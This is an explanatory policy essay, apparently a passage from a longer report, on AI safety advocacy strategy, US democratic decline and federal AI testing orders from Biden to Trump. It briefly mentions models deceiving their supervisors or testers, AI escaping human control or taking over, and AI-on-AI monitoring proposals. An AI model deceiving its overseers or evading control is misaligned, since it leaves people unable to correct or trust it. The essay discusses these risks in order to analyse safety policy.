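This warning looks weaker after 2026. In mid-2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the strongest state laws on advanced AI into federal law and given the government's testing centre more money and power. In return, industry would have got preemption of many state laws on AI development. Leicht praised the draft in *The Flood*, but he had thought the state laws hardly worth fighting for. Without them, Trahan and Obernolte would have had no model to copy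 and much less to offer industry in return.

### One movement or many

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, had at first recommended building institutions before passing regulation. Testing institutes met little resistance when they were founded and could gain the credibility needed to propose rules later. Early regulation imposed burdens immediately to prevent harms that had not yet happened. Safety advocates' briefings left some politicians with an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens. The advocates lost credibility when the evidence showed that AI's capabilities were limited at the time.

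In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, the second part of his 2025 series, Leicht proposed dividing the work among distinct groups. He observed that safety organisations shared funders, staff backgrounds and opinions, so one group's mistake hurt them all. A group allied with displaced workers might lose the trust of security officials, who would then also distrust the experts they needed in a crisis. He wanted openly Republican groups, openly left-wing groups and specialists in a single risk, with real disagreements among them, and he wanted neutral research kept apart from campaigning. Separating the groups in this way is an answer to common-cause failure, since a government hostile to one group might still listen to another.

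Leicht's later essays are warier of public attention. *Seductive Salience* (April 2026) argues that once an AI issue becomes prominent, policy follows the economy and the national mood more than the merits. Public pressure is good at blocking policies. A very broad coalition helped defeat proposals for a moratorium on state AI laws, and Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* describes growing nervousness on the right about one such proposal. But the coalition could not agree on what to pass instead.

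By mid-2026 Leicht thought the movement had bet too heavily on that coalition. Prominent safety groups rejected the Trahan–Obernolte draft because of preemption, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. The groups expected a better offer later, and most of their allies would never have accepted preemption in exchange for narrow rules on AI safety. Leicht considered this a reasonable bet for one organisation but a risky one for a whole movement. He feared that other politicians would be afraid to propose compromises, but admitted that the bill would probably have failed anyway.

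### The argument from democratic legitimacy

There is also a moral argument for adapting. In a democracy, voters are entitled to change AI policy by changing the government. If they dislike the result, they know whom to blame and can vote again. A measure designed to survive any change of government weakens that control, so its supporters should give voters a better reason for it than their own confidence that it is right. If they are wrong, the measure will be hard to correct.

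*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* makes a related criticism. It calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to act in ways that increase the community's power, whatever their motives. Outsiders have some reason to be suspicious when the community designs rules to outlast elections.

An election is often weak evidence of what voters want on a particular issue. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so he had every right to do it. Still, AI barely featured in his 2024 debate with Biden, as the host of ChinaTalk recalls, and few people can have based their vote on it. Respecting the election result means accepting the repeal, but not treating it as the public's considered judgement.

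Adapting policy can itself involve avoiding public scrutiny. Leicht suggests using political spending to keep technical questions out of public debate for a time, so that representatives can reach compromises and voters can judge the record afterwards. He admits to democratic qualms about this, which seem justified because voters can't judge a record they have hardly heard about.

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing for policy that still works under an unfriendly government. One example is the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. An employee who suffered retaliation could go to federal court if the Labor Department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, so officials could not stall the case indefinitely. The essay also proposes reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which lost its funding in 1995. It concedes that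 spreading out authority can slow down good policy too.

These proposals need less justification than a rule that fixes the content of AI policy. A government could still promote AI as fast as it liked with the whistleblower law in force, and a later Congress could repeal the law. But the law would make it harder for the government to keep voters from learning about a danger.

### Irreversible harm and the protection of minorities

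A stricter measure, such as a lasting limit on dangerous models, needs a stronger defence. One defence is that elections can correct a mistake only if the damage can be undone. Voters who regret a tax cut can elect someone to reverse it, but no election could reverse a pandemic or restore human control over an AI system that had escaped it. A government that allows such a disaster takes the choice away from every later electorate, so the principle that voters should be able to change course supports restraint.

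This defence supports restraint that keeps options open, such as compulsory testing with a regular review. It is harder to justify a permanent ban this way, because delay can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before AI helps to find a treatment. Opponents of regulation could also say that America would never recover from losing the AI race to China. The strength of the defence therefore depends on the evidence for the particular danger and for the measure's ability to reduce it.

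The other defence is that democracies already limit what a majority may do to everyone else. AI risk falls partly on children, foreigners and future generations, who have no vote. If a majority accepts a small chance of catastrophe in return for faster growth, it accepts that chance on their behalf too.

This defence protects people from serious harm, but it gives safety advocates who lose an election no right to keep their policies. Constitutional rights also mostly restrain the state, while an AI safety law requires the state to restrain a company. The defence works best for an employee punished for reporting a danger, or a company punished for refusing an official demand.

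### What adaptation costs

Advocates who adapt clumsily can end up with fewer allies than before. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (May 2025), Leicht warned that officials notice when an organisation that spent years calling for regulation suddenly describes its projects as "America First". Such an organisation loses its standing as a neutral expert without becoming one of the party's allies. Adapting convincingly is also risky, because the commitments that win one party's trust tend to lose the other's. Leicht pointed out that Republicans might well lose the midterms, which they did in November 2026.

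Research also suffers if an organisation discards every idea that the present Congress would reject, since some of those ideas might suit the next one. Adopting officials' language can also help the wrong cause. Many advocates had talked about winning the AI race to get officials' attention. The Trump administration then used similar language to justify scrapping Biden's framework for controlling the worldwide spread of AI chips, against most advice from AI policy specialists.

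Leicht counted competition with China and the protection of American workers among the areas where safety advocates and the administration naturally agreed, but not controls that would hurt American exporters. The approval of H200 sales to China seven months later fits that distinction well. Chip controls had been one of the most promising shared goals, so the approval shows how fragile such agreement can be.

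### When an adapted measure stops working

Whittlestone's condition that a policy must genuinely serve the government's goal guards against advocates misleading officials. Advocates also have to check that the policy still reduces the risk they originally wanted to address. Better security at a data centre can stop a foreign spy from stealing a model, but it doesn't stop the company from releasing a dangerous one. A testing centre that checks only whether models can help with cyberattacks may miss a model that deceives its testers. The centre may still be worth having because its engineers could later study deception, but it offers no protection against deception until they do.

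Some adapted measures are worse than nothing. A programme that improves security but also pushes companies to release models sooner to beat China could raise overall risk. Leicht thinks rules for the most advanced AI may need to be so precise that a second-best version does harm.

Suppose a strict law would lower the risk of a catastrophe by 20 percentage points but has only a 5 per cent chance of passing, so its expected benefit is 1 point. An adapted law with a 50 per cent chance of passing is better if it would lower the risk by more than 2 points. If the adapted law would also preempt state laws that already lower the risk by 3 points, it has to lower the risk by more than 5 points.

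These numbers are invented, but the dispute over the Trahan–Obernolte draft also depended on how much safety the federal rules would add, how much the state laws already provided, and how likely a better offer was. An advocate who expects a much better law soon should ask for more before accepting preemption. One who expects dangerous AI to arrive before that law should be more willing to settle, if the federal rules would achieve more than the state laws they replace.

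## Two responses: work that needs little political support, and defending institutions

Whittlestone and Leicht look for measures that the government of the day will accept. Others agree that safety policy depends on politics but draw different conclusions. Some focus on work that needs little political support, such as technical research and safeguards cheap enough for a reluctant company to adopt. Others try to protect the elections, courts and civil service that any future safety law would rely on.

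### Success without much cooperation

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early version of the case for work that needs little political support in 2023, under the phrase "success without dignity". He imagined a future in which the AI safety field barely grew, gained no extra influence and made no surprising discoveries. Even in that future, he thought humanity would have more than a 10 per cent chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

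In Karnofsky's story, companies must first make the earliest roughly human-level AI systems safe. He thought this might be easy or extremely hard. Companies could have AI systems criticise one another, search for situations in which a model misbehaves, and study what goes on inside it. They would have commercial reasons to do some of this, since a model that misbehaves can get its maker sued.

Someone must then stop other developers from releasing dangerous systems. Karnofsky hoped that large numbers of safe AI systems would help. They might find a cheap alignment method that everyone adopts, make computer networks so secure that a rogue AI could do little harm, or demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose strict standards. Only the last needs government action, so hostile politics would make success less likely but still possible.

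Karnofsky expected society to handle AI badly, with flawed tests and careless staff even at the best companies. He compared these flawed safeguards to a bed net full of holes, which may still prevent malaria. This is a good argument against fatalism, but a 10 per cent chance of success is a poor reason to stop seeking political support.

Part of Karnofsky's optimism now looks less justified. When he wrote, developers trained models mainly to predict text, with a little reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the end. He expected them to reward models more for the results of long tasks, which gives a model more chances to do well by deceiving its supervisors. Developers now use this kind of training much more.

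### Plans that survive a false assumption

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has criticised AI companies' safety plans for needing too many things to go right. The writer considers Google's plan of April 2025 the best that any leading AI company has published, but counts eight conditions it depends on. The writer prefers "breadth-first" plans, which combine several actions that work under different conditions, so that a false assumption defeats only some of them. Google's plan has a little of this breadth, because it includes measures both to stop a model from pursuing harmful goals and to limit the damage if it does.

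As a hypothetical example, a plan that needs eight independent conditions, each with a 90 per cent chance of holding, has a 43 per cent chance of success. With three alternative plans, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 78 per cent. But if all three need access to an advanced model, losing that access would make them all fail. A breadth-first plan for a hostile political environment should therefore include some work that needs nothing from the government and some that needs nothing from AI companies.

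One plan from Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Greenblatt works, is for a hypothetical AI developer that takes the danger seriously but has rivals that may not. Until AI begins to speed up AI research considerably, the company keeps pace with its rivals and spends most of its safety budget on preparation, which includes warning others, improving its security and learning how to get trustworthy safety research out of AI systems. The plan needs little from governments, though it depends heavily on the company's leaders.

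Redwood has also considered a much less helpful company, in which perhaps ten employees worry about losing control of AI and most of their colleagues don't. Those ten could use one AI system to monitor another for suspicious behaviour, or collect evidence that a model is misbehaving. They would have to avoid anything that noticeably slowed their colleagues down. Greenblatt's Plan D is similar.

### Research that nobody has to use

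Another forum writer argues that safety research can backfire when no regulator requires companies to use it. Cautious companies slow down to adopt the new safeguards and fall behind reckless ones that ignore them. The gap then grows, because investors favour the faster companies and better models speed up those companies' own research. Eventually, a company that ignored the research is likely to build the most powerful AI. The writer would put more money into lobbying and policy work, so that every company has to meet the same standard.

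The writer admits that the weakest premise is that caution slows a company down, and much depends on the size of the effect. If a safeguard slows a company by 2 per cent, then after two years the company is about two weeks behind a rival without it. At 20 per cent it is nearly five months behind, which could use up most of the lead that Greenblatt's Plan C relies on. The objection is therefore strong against safeguards that cause long delays. It is weak against those that cause short ones, unless small leads grow very quickly.

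Even reckless companies may adopt some safety research because it improves their products. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't lie to them. But a test that might delay a launch will appeal mainly to companies that are already cautious, and such tests may matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

Research can also lead to regulation. The Trump administration turned back towards testing after Claude Mythos alarmed officials, so a government may act on evidence of what a model can do even if general warnings did not persuade it. This can happen only if someone gathers the evidence and is free to publish it.

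### The permissions that remain

Researchers need salaries and computing power. A hostile government can cancel its own research grants, and private money comes from few sources. According to *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* (2025), more than half of effective altruism's funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that relies mostly on Dustin Moskovitz. If Moskovitz lost interest, or stopped giving under pressure from officials, many seemingly independent projects would lose funding at the same time.

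Foreign researchers also need visas, and a government that limits immigration in general can refuse them even if it has no objection to AI safety. A research group can open an office abroad, but its staff may then be far from the companies they hope to influence.

Outsiders can study open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, without asking a company or an official. These models are usually less capable than the leading ones, and a safeguard that works on an older model may fail on a newer one. To test it properly, outsiders need access to the newer model, and the company can withdraw that access at any time. Company employees have access, but they can do this work only while their managers tolerate it.

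Theoretical work and research on open-weight models therefore need the least political support, but they also give researchers the least influence over the most capable models. A safety team inside a company has more influence over those models but depends more on political support. Neither approach can make a rival company take precautions, which is the main thing a law would add.

### Defending democracy as AI safety work

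The case for defending institutions is that if only a law can bind a reckless company, people who want such a law need elections that can change the government, courts that make officials obey the law, and civil servants competent to enforce it. Protecting these institutions helps with many possible safety laws, including those nobody has drafted yet.

The case is more urgent because human-level AI may arrive soon. *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* takes seriously a forecast that AI will match human abilities generally either by about 2030 to 2032 or several decades later. If the earlier date is right, the Trump administration will write the first rules. The essay argues that this administration has little interest in expert advice, and objects to Trump listening to Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who dismisses AI risk. Many supporters of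 the administration would answer that voters chose it knowing its views on regulation.

Some people also worry that AI could make autocracy permanent. One forum writer points to China's network of facial recognition cameras and doubts that an uprising could succeed against a state with such tools. Another accepts that institutional inertia might normally protect American democracy, but doubts that it would do so if leaders could use advanced AI to keep power. On this view, a dictatorship supported by AI is itself one of the disasters that AI safety should prevent.

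In early 2025, the forum post on whether American democracy was at risk tried to compare this work with other causes. Its author rated the problem as very important and fairly neglected, but was unsure how much anyone could do about it. Suggestions included supporting members of Congress who might defy the president, protecting people who faced legal harassment, funding lawsuits and helping the press.

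Another forum member thought the effective altruism movement had undervalued the 2024 election, given how soon powerful AI might arrive. A sceptic replied that the result had not been close, and that a movement unable to get SB 1047 into law in one state was unlikely to have changed a presidential election. The sceptic added that some in the movement had preferred Trump.

### How far American democracy has declined

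V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, produces some of the most widely used measures of democracy. Its Liberal Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 1 on the quality of their elections, civil liberties, the rule of law, and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the executive. The US score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, which put the country 51st out of 179. No other country's score fell as far that year, and only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 show a larger one-year drop.

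These scores are estimates. Usually at least five experts rate each item for a country, and V-Dem combines their answers statistically. For 2025, V-Dem estimates about a two-thirds chance that the true American score is between 0.51 and 0.62.

Weaker checks on the president account for much of the fall. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) scores legislative constraints on the executive at 0.61, down from 0.86 a year earlier. Judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters.

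V-Dem rates the conduct of elections only in election years, so its 2025 scores still use the 2024 elections. Nord and colleagues therefore called the 2026 midterms decisive. The Democrats' victory shows that voters could still remove the governing party from control of Congress. A Democratic Congress will probably question the president more, which could raise the score that fell furthest. Some of the drop may therefore reflect which party controlled Congress in 2025 rather than lasting damage to the institution. Party control can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans also held both houses in 2017, when the index fell by only 0.08.

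Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* compares V-Dem with two other indices, one from the advocacy group Freedom House and one from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research business.

| Index and scale | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 | −24% |
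| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 90 | 84 | 81 | −4% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 | −3% |

All three show a decline, but its size differs greatly between them. Freedom House still classes the United States as free. Someone who reads only V-Dem might think American democracy is close to collapse, while the other two might suggest a slow decline that began a decade ago.

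Part of the disagreement is about what democracy means. People who want an elected president to control prosecutors and civil servants have little reason to accept an index that treats checks on the president as part of democracy. V-Dem's narrower Electoral Democracy Index gives less weight to those checks. It fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74, but the US decline was still the largest of any country. Experts saw little or no change in elections and voting rights, and much more pressure on the press and free expression.

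### Whether the experts exaggerate

In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether democracy was declining worldwide. They argued that measures that need little personal judgement show much less decline than experts' ratings do. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* describes two explanations they considered. Leaders may have learned to weaken democracy in ways that the simpler measures miss, or constant news about democratic decline may have made experts quicker to see it.

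Teorell, Gerring and Lindberg replied for V-Dem that any such index has to balance the risk of bias against the need to cover everything democracy involves. A count of election defeats, for example, is hard to bias but can't show whether a government has frightened journalists.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested one form of bias on 334 of V-Dem's experts. They asked about half of them about democracy worldwide before asking about the country they knew best, and asked the others in the opposite order. If pessimism about the world makes experts more pessimistic about particular countries, the first group should have given lower ratings. Its ratings were lower by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also asked about local restaurants, and there the effect was twice as large and statistically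 significant. This suggests that the experts were harder to influence on the subject they knew.

This result makes Little and Meng's explanation less likely, but it is weak evidence about the American score for 2025. The experts answered in 2024, before Trump's second term, and only about one in five of those V-Dem invited took part. Marquardt and colleagues tested whether the experts were pessimistic about the world, whereas conservative critics suspect them of hostility to one president. Liberty Nation's *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing* makes that charge, and quotes V-Dem's founding director as saying that the United States is moving towards dictatorship. An expert can hold that opinion and still rate fairly, but the critics have some reason to ask for evidence that the experts do.

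Ordinary people's opinions of American democracy seem to vary with who is in power. Pew Research Center found that the share of Republicans who call it a good example for other countries rose from 17 per cent in April 2024 to 38 per cent in March 2026. Among Democrats it fell from 22 to 12 per cent. Most experts know much more about the subject, but a similar effect could have influenced them.

Three organisations that use different methods all report a decline, so the direction of the change is fairly clear, but its size is much less certain. A plan that makes sense only if America is about to become a dictatorship therefore rests on weaker evidence than one that makes sense as long as the president faces fewer checks than before.

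### The case for giving to candidates

Campaign donations are one of the few kinds of democracy work whose return supporters have tried to calculate. *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* recommended Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, both candidates for Congress, to readers who cared about AI safety. Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a law on transparency at large AI developers. For readers with other priorities, the essay recommended mostly moderate Democrats who might win Republican seats.

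The essay argues that small donors have an unusual advantage here. Federal law lets one person give a candidate at most $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. Giving the maximum to everyone on the essay's main list would cost $64,000, and a billionaire could give those candidates no more. Campaigns also pay less for advertising than outside groups, and can plan how to use all their donations under a single strategy. But the essay acknowledges that nobody knows what it costs to change a vote, and that too much outside money can make a candidate less popular.

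Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated that each $85,000 to $105,000 donated would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. This equals the maximum primary donation from 24 to 30 people. He also estimated that a victory would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by two basis points (0.02 percentage points). Together, these estimates imply a cost of about $4 million to $5 million per basis point of risk reduction. A reader compared this with a threshold of $100 million per basis point, below which such spending would count as a good bet.

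The weak part of this calculation is the estimate of how much one member of Congress could reduce the risk. If Bores's victory would have reduced it by a tenth of the estimated amount, the cost would be $40 million to $50 million per basis point, still under the threshold. At a hundredth of that amount, the cost would be far above the threshold. Nobody has good evidence for choosing among these figures, since a new member has one vote in 435 and may or may not persuade others.

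### When results are hard to trace

The primary in June 2026 shows how hard it is to check such estimates afterwards. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) described a contest between two parts of the industry. Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helps fund, spent $7.6 million against Bores. Groups that Anthropic partly funded spent more than $10 million supporting him, and an Anthropic investor pledged another $3.5 million.

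By the end, AI groups had spent over $27 million, most of it for Bores. With most votes counted, he had 35 per cent and Micah Lasher had 39. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives several reasons not to treat this as a simple victory for the industry. Lasher had been the favourite from the start. The retiring congressman and the state governor endorsed him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to support him. Some observers thought the attacks on Bores had made him better known.

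Bores's defeat therefore doesn't show that Neyman's estimate was wrong. Neyman was advising people who could give a campaign a few thousand dollars early on, and each extra dollar must have mattered less once millions had come in. Two months before the vote, he wrote in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) that a small number of votes had become more likely to decide the race, but the gap was four points, which is not especially close.

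The industry's message to other politicians may matter more than the election result. Bores had warned that the spending against him would deter lawmakers from regulating AI. Politicians could also conclude that supporting AI safety brings in money, as it did for Bores. After winning, Lasher promised not to take his cues from either side.

Supporters of democracy work can reply that work can be useful even when its results can't be traced. Courts have sometimes kept their independence after years of pressure, though nobody can prove which voter, lawsuit or newspaper saved it. Other countries offer some evidence too. Nord and colleagues list ten where democracy is recovering after a decline, including five that reversed the decline before democracy broke down. Elections brought the change in Brazil, Poland, Guatemala and Botswana. But Poland's scores are still lower than in 2015, and Zambia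 is already declining again. These cases show that countries can recover, but not what an extra donation would achieve.

### Whether the field is too crowded

Defending American democracy already attracts a great deal of money and effort. One forum member said the 2024 Democratic presidential campaign received around $2 billion in donations. Another, who doubted that democracy was in danger, said there are many liberal lawyers and asked which worthwhile lawsuit had failed for lack of money. The second member has a point about lawsuits in general, since Nord and colleagues cite a count of more than 600 lawsuits against the administration.

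Supporters answer that only parts of the field are crowded. One forum member argued that most people work on the immediate threats to American democracy, while few work on the underlying causes that sustain them, such as the role of money in politics and the rules for primaries and voting. The commenter also thought the movement could help other donors spend their money better by assessing democracy charities, as it already does health charities.

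This reply is persuasive for someone who has decades to work, but less so for someone who expects very powerful AI by 2030. Electoral reforms usually take many years, and a state that changes its voting rules today may elect few people under them before 2030. Someone who expects powerful AI that soon has better reason to support a candidate in a close primary or a particular court case.

Others doubted that people in effective altruism would be much good at politics. One commenter suggested that they find and support people who are. Another disagreed, arguing that campaigns also need people who will tell leaders unwelcome facts about public opinion, and that technical people may be more willing to do so.

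### Whether taking sides closes doors

American political donations are public, and Neyman warned his readers that giving to Bores could harm a later career in the federal government. *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* advises anyone willing and able to serve in the Trump administration to do that instead of donating. It argues that officials restrained Trump during his first term, and that a principled official can still protect good AI policy from the inside.

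In a reply to Neyman, one forum member called such fears exaggerated because people forget and change their minds, and gave the example of Vice President Vance, who had criticised Trump before joining him. But Vance was a prominent politician with more to offer than an applicant for a junior post. Nord and colleagues also report that the administration removed senior officials it considered disloyal from several departments. The risk is probably worth taking seriously for people who want to work for this administration, but it is small for most others.

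The same objection applies to organisations, which can lose one party's trust by campaigning for the other. Supporters of democracy work answer that much of it isn't partisan. An advocate can defend fair elections, court orders and independent inspectors whichever party is in power, and support candidates from both parties who do the same.

That answer is sound in principle, but it may not persuade officials who see criticism of the president's methods as an attack on their party. Dividing the work, as Leicht suggests, would help more. Groups that brief both parties on AI could stay out of elections and leave donations to individuals who don't speak for them. The separation has to be real, because officials can look up donations and will notice if the same few donors fund both the groups and the campaigns.

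## Did US federal safety measures survive a change of president?

US federal AI safety measures partly survived the change of president in January 2025. President Biden had built his AI safety policy mostly on executive action, and President Trump revoked the central order on his first day in office. However, Trump kept the government's testing centre, and in 2026 his administration began to build its own process for examining advanced models before release.

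### What Biden's order required

In October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its strictest rules applied to large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Such a model might help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws for cyberattacks, or escape human control by deception. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Utah's HB 286 later used the 10^26 figure.

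Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against theft of the model weights, and their safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defence, to make the reports compulsory. But developers did not need permission to release a model, and the reporting rules gave nobody the power to stop a release, even if the test results were alarming.

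The order also gave NIST, the federal standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems. It required the Energy Department to plan tools for checking whether models could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and the Defense and Homeland Security departments to try out AI systems that find and repair flaws in government software. Other sections covered workers, discrimination and equity. Ball thought this kind of breadth had turned many Republicans against AI safety.

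### Repeal and the reasons for it

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, together with many of Biden's other orders. He justified the revocations in general terms in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), accusing Biden of embedding "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" throughout the government.

Three days later Trump signed a second order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Biden had required federal agencies to show that their AI tools weren't harming the public or stop using them. Trump told the White House to revise and reissue those rules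 rather than abolish them, Fortune (2025) reported.

In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the administration objected that Biden's requirements were burdensome, would "stifle private sector innovation" and threatened America's lead in AI. It also wanted AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Supporters outside government made similar arguments. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told his followers that most problems in AI need faster innovation, according to The Washington Times (2025).

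These objections are stronger against some parts of the order than others. The reporting rules had nothing to do with equity and applied only to developers of very large models, who could easily afford to write a report. An administration with only these objections could have kept the reporting rules and dropped the rest. It might answer that mandatory reporting tends to lead to rules requiring companies to get permission, which is a reasonable fear, but about a possible future burden rather than an existing one.

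### A testing centre under a new name

The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and leading companies had voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The new administration kept the institute, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new version as "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science".

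According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But he also wanted the centre to evaluate new AI systems and look for vulnerabilities in them. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, found this language somewhat contradictory and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, was more positive. Its statement, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under another name.

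The centre's work over the following months mostly fits the more positive reading. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release. Publishing an assessment of a Chinese rival suited a government preoccupied with competition, so the report is weak evidence that the centre could have criticised an American model as freely. OpenAI and Anthropic also maintained the relationships with the centre that they had begun under Biden. The only compulsory safety effort Biden had built was gone, but Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) goes too far in claiming that the administration spent its first year dismantling "every meaningful AI safety effort" of his.

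### The Mythos model and the cancelled order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and said it was too dangerous to release publicly. A preview version had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order*. An attacker with such a model could exploit flaws before anyone had repaired them. Anthropic therefore gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing, a $100 million programme to improve cyber defences.

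The administration responded to Mythos before it had a policy. On 30 April it blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Jones Walker. Officials were also discussing much stricter rules than Biden's. Tom's Hardware reports that an early draft of a new executive order would have made government vetting of models mandatory. Politico reported in May that companies might need a government "green light" before releasing advanced models, according to the Miami Herald. Some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

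Mythos was probably the main cause of this change, but some of the president's advisers had changed too. The Week's *AI* cites a journalist who also credits new regulation abroad and the departure in March of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief AI adviser. The remaining officials disagreed. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* relays a Politico report, based on anonymous White House sources, describing three factions. Sacks's allies wanted to protect innovation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles wanted companies to voluntarily show their models to the government first.

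By May the third faction seemed to have won. Trump was due to sign a draft order on 21 May asking companies to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The order carried no penalties and ruled out licensing. Sacks phoned to object hours before the ceremony, and Trump cancelled it. The next morning Trump said the order would get in the way while America was leading China. Lee concluded that federal AI safety regulation was on "indefinite hold".

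### The June order

Trump signed a revised version twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. BillTrack50's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lists it as Executive Order 14409. Under the order, federal agencies first had to strengthen their own cyber defences. The Treasury also had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share newly discovered software flaws and distribute fixes.

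To examine new models, the agencies write classified tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and defence, uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", organisations that get early use of the model to improve their defences. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

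Sources disagree about how much Trump had weakened the order. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* called it "significantly pared-back", and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico describing it as the industry's latest victory. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the text is nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists only two notable differences, the shorter period of access and a mention of the Commerce Secretary among the officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, who works at BGR and used to advise Vice President Vance, thinks Sacks "lost the war" despite delaying the order.

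Cooksey is right about the text. Even the clause against licensing was in both versions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Officials had made a bigger retreat earlier, when they gave up the idea of compulsory vetting. Still, the cut from 90 days to 30 could matter in practice, because testers have less time to find out what a model can do. Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days. Sacks called the cut "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying a release. He also said the White House had agreed to cover only models with a large jump in cyber capability, not every new version of an existing one.

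The two orders overlap less than Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, suggested when he said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

| | Biden's order (October 2023) | Trump's order (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | None, since access is voluntary |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
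| Models covered | At first, those above a threshold of computing operations | Those the NSA's director selects, using classified tests |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Agencies in charge | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA |

Trump's order is stronger in that testing a model directly is better than reading the developer's own account of it, but it is weaker on information that developers would rather not disclose. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before deployment. That is true of the president and his senior officials, but CAISI had been testing models before release all along.

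The administration sees no contradiction between repealing Biden's order and signing this one. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump again takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers and presents the new process as collaboration with industry against foreign threats. On that view, the order is not a return to regulation, because any company can decline to take part.

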